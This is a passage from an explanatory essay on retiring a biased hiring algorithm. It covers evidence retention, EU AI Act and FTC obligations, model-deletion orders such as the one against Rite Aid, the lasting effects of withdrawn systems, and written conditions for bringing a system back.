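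US employers must keep application records for at least a year, and if someone files a discrimination charge, they must keep the relevant records until the case ends. A company that expects a lawsuit must also preserve evidence. If it deletes files to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the files were unfavourable to the company. The age claim against Workday covers applications since September 2020, so both sides may need evidence of how the software worked years ago.

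A company that withdraws a system can keep a sealed copy of the model, its cut-off score, the applicants' files, their scores and the outcomes. Without the model, nobody can rerun a rejected applicant's file to see which input counted against her. The company should keep the copy away from engineers who train new models, put one person in charge of access, and delete it once the last deadline for claims has passed. The GDPR can permit this, because people's right to have their data erased does not cover data needed for legal claims. If a regulator orders deletion while a lawsuit is pending, the company should consult the regulator and the court before destroying anything.

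Lawyers may also discourage a memo that says the scorer discriminated, because a plaintiff could obtain it and show it to a jury. US evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove fault, but courts often don't extend this protection to the analysis that led to the repair. The company could have its lawyers run the analysis, as Workday did with its bias tests, but legal privilege does not protect the underlying facts. A plaintiff who gets the application records can calculate the selection rates herself.

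If the company keeps no record of why it withdrew a model, a new team may find the finished model two years later and switch it back on. The company can reduce the legal risk of keeping a record by making it factual and keeping legal advice separate. Engineers should record findings the next team needs, such as "Impact ratio 0.70 over 12,000 applicants," but not draw legal conclusions such as "We violated Title VII."

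### Telling customers and regulators

The EU AI Act's duties for vendors of high-risk systems have been postponed until December 2027 for hiring software. A vendor with reason to think its system breaches the act will then have to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and inform the customers who use it. Under the act, withdrawing a system means keeping it from new customers, while recalling it means getting it back from existing customers or disabling it. If the system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, the vendor will also have to investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

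Similarly, an employer that has reason to think the system poses such a risk even when used as instructed must suspend use and tell the vendor and the authorities. Vendors must generally report serious incidents within 15 days. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, which seem to cover unlawful discrimination. But since the act sets no acceptable level of bias, a vendor could argue that a ratio of 0.70 is not a breach and leave its product on the market during the dispute.

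US discrimination law has no general duty like this, but anything a company chooses to announce must be true. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, still pursues false claims about AI. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the agency's case against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text. Workado said it had developed the tool with a broad range of material, but according to the FTC, the model was trained or fine-tuned mainly to classify academic writing. A vendor that relaunches its scorer as "bias-free" after testing it on only one customer's applicants could face a similar complaint.

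### Rite Aid and orders to delete models

The FTC has sometimes ordered companies to destroy their models. It did so in the Cambridge Analytica case in 2019 and then in a case against Everalbum, a photo app that had kept pictures from people who had deactivated their accounts. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a model is a product of its training data, so deleting only the data would leave the company with the benefit. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, who argued that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from algorithms built with it.

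The FTC applied this remedy to a system it considered unfair in its order against the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or causing trouble. Two vendors helped it build a database of tens of thousands of pictures, many of them poor-quality images from security cameras, employees' phones or news stories. The software alerted staff when it matched a customer to one of these pictures.

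According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches. It sometimes matched a customer to someone whose picture came from a store thousands of miles away, or flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. Acting on false alerts, employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave, called the police, or accused them of theft in front of friends and family. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the technology and discouraged employees from revealing it.

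The FTC alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. That comparison is between neighbourhoods, so it doesn't give error rates by race. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it or tracked false matches afterwards, so it probably couldn't have supplied those rates. The company settled in December 2023 but said it did "fundamentally disagree" with the facial recognition allegations, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*.

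The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in March 2024, banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores and online for five years but did not impose a fine. The company had 45 days to delete the photos and videos, and any models derived from them, "unless prohibited by law". It also had to find the businesses that had received this material and tell them to delete it.

The order changed little in the stores. Biometric Update's *Rite Aid’s proposed biometrics ban would sideline it for 5 years* reported that Rite Aid said it had stopped using the software more than three years earlier, when a pilot ended. The order required Rite Aid to notify people flagged by a future system, but not to find people its staff had already wrongly accused. Deleting the pictures protected customers' privacy, but it may have destroyed some of the evidence that could have identified these people.

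The FTC now seems much less likely to issue such an order. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to review past orders and seek to change those that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing assistant that could produce fake customer reviews, because it no longer thought the complaint described a violation. The order had banned a service and did not concern discrimination, but its reversal shows that the agency is willing to undo AI settlements.

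*US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that commissioner Mark Meador called deletion one of "the more extreme measures", although he said all options remained open. The FTC's March 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid required no deletion, even though the site had given about three million user photos to the facial-recognition company Clarifai in 2014. Clarifai deleted the photos and the models trained on them anyway, and certified this to the FTC in April, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*.

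A US company with an unfair résumé scorer currently has little reason to expect a federal order to delete it. The FTC has given up disparate impact cases, and a scorer trained on lawfully collected applications wouldn't fit Slaughter's original argument. The company still has to decide for itself whether to keep the model.

### What outlasts the system

Deleting a model does not remove all its effects. Ehsan and colleagues (2022) called the effects that remain the "algorithmic imprint". They used 47 interviews to study the withdrawn A-level grading algorithm in Bangladesh, one of more than 160 countries where students take these exams. Even after the exam boards dropped the algorithm, for example, students' replacement grades came from assessments that teachers had prepared as inputs for it.

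For six months the call-centre company's scorer helped choose whom to hire, so a new model trained on the files from that period will learn little about the kinds of applicants the scorer turned away. Recruiters may also have come to distrust the features that the scorer marked down. The company can't fully undo these effects, but it can label every file with the process used to decide it, so that engineers can leave those months out or give them less weight.

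The system itself may also return. Within about a month after Los Angeles police stopped using the predictive policing software PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. Johnson and colleagues report that dozens of US cities had contracts for the software, many of them previously undisclosed, while other cities, such as Palo Alto, dropped it. SoundThinking, another police technology company, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and was still maintaining versions of the software when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

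Chappidi and Singh think abandoned systems are likely to return, although they did not measure how often this happens. Malta stopped its Safe City video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. A practitioner whose team had dropped the tool for identifying high-risk labour operations said they might revisit it if they had a close partnership with front-line organisations. In three other survey cases, the organisation found outsourcing cheaper or easier. A cancelled project can therefore return as a purchased system, possibly through a department that never heard about the first attempt.

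Large companies have also returned to facial recognition, for narrower uses. In 2023 IBM won a contract worth about £54.7 million to develop a biometrics platform for the British Home Office, including a system that matches faces for police and immigration staff. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 letter to Congress, which ruled out "general-purpose" facial recognition and its use for mass surveillance. The letter's wording allows that reading, but few people who read the headlines in 2020 would have expected the contract.

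Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition feature in November 2021 and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. In October 2024 it began testing facial recognition again, to catch scam advertisements that use celebrities' pictures and to help people recover locked accounts. Meta said it would delete the facial data after each comparison. These uses carry less risk than identifying strangers in photos, so the return may be justified. But outsiders could have judged that decision more easily if Meta had published its conditions for a return when it shut the feature down.

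### Written terms for a return

Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down the conditions for revisiting an abandoned system and keep them up to date. The Rite Aid order is a useful model because it set conditions for any biometric security system the company might use after the ban ended. The order required Rite Aid to assess the risks in writing, test the system under realistic conditions, and check whether errors varied by race, sex, age or disability, alone or in combination. The board was to receive the assessment every year. Rite Aid could not use a system without sound scientific evidence that it was likely to be accurate, or if the company had reason to believe that a risk of discrimination remained. Rite Aid had closed all its stores by October 2025 (Washington Examiner, *Rite Aid closes all of its stores nationwide*, 2025), so nobody will learn how well these terms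 would have worked there.

The order did not say how accurate was accurate enough. The call-centre company can be more specific, and it should write its terms when it withdraws the scorer, before anyone has a new version to defend:

| Subject | Condition | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| The fault | Engineers have identified what caused the gap, and the new version does not rely on it or on a close proxy | An engineer from outside the project |
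| The test | The scorer runs for three months without recruiters seeing its scores; its impact ratio is at least 0.8, and it picks capable people at least as well as the recruiters do | An analyst from outside the project |
| Past applicants | Recruiters have reviewed the files of everyone the old version rejected | The head of recruitment |
| The first release | The scorer decides a random half of applications for three months, then switches off unless someone renews it | The person who stopped the old version |
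| The deadline | If no version has passed within two years, the company deletes the model, except for the sealed copy | The chief executive |

Three months would give the company about 6,000 applicants. If the new scorer's true ratio were still 0.70, it would reach 0.8 by luck in only about one in 400 tests. If its true ratio were 0.83, it would fail about one time in six, and the company would have to decide whether to extend the test. A stricter condition would require the whole confidence interval to lie above 0.8. A scorer with a true ratio of 0.83 would need about 26,000 applicants, or 13 months, to meet it. The company could reasonably require this for a full release and allow the limited release sooner.

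The terms should cover any software that scores the company's applicants, whatever it is called and whoever built it. Otherwise, a manager could avoid them by buying a similar system from a vendor.
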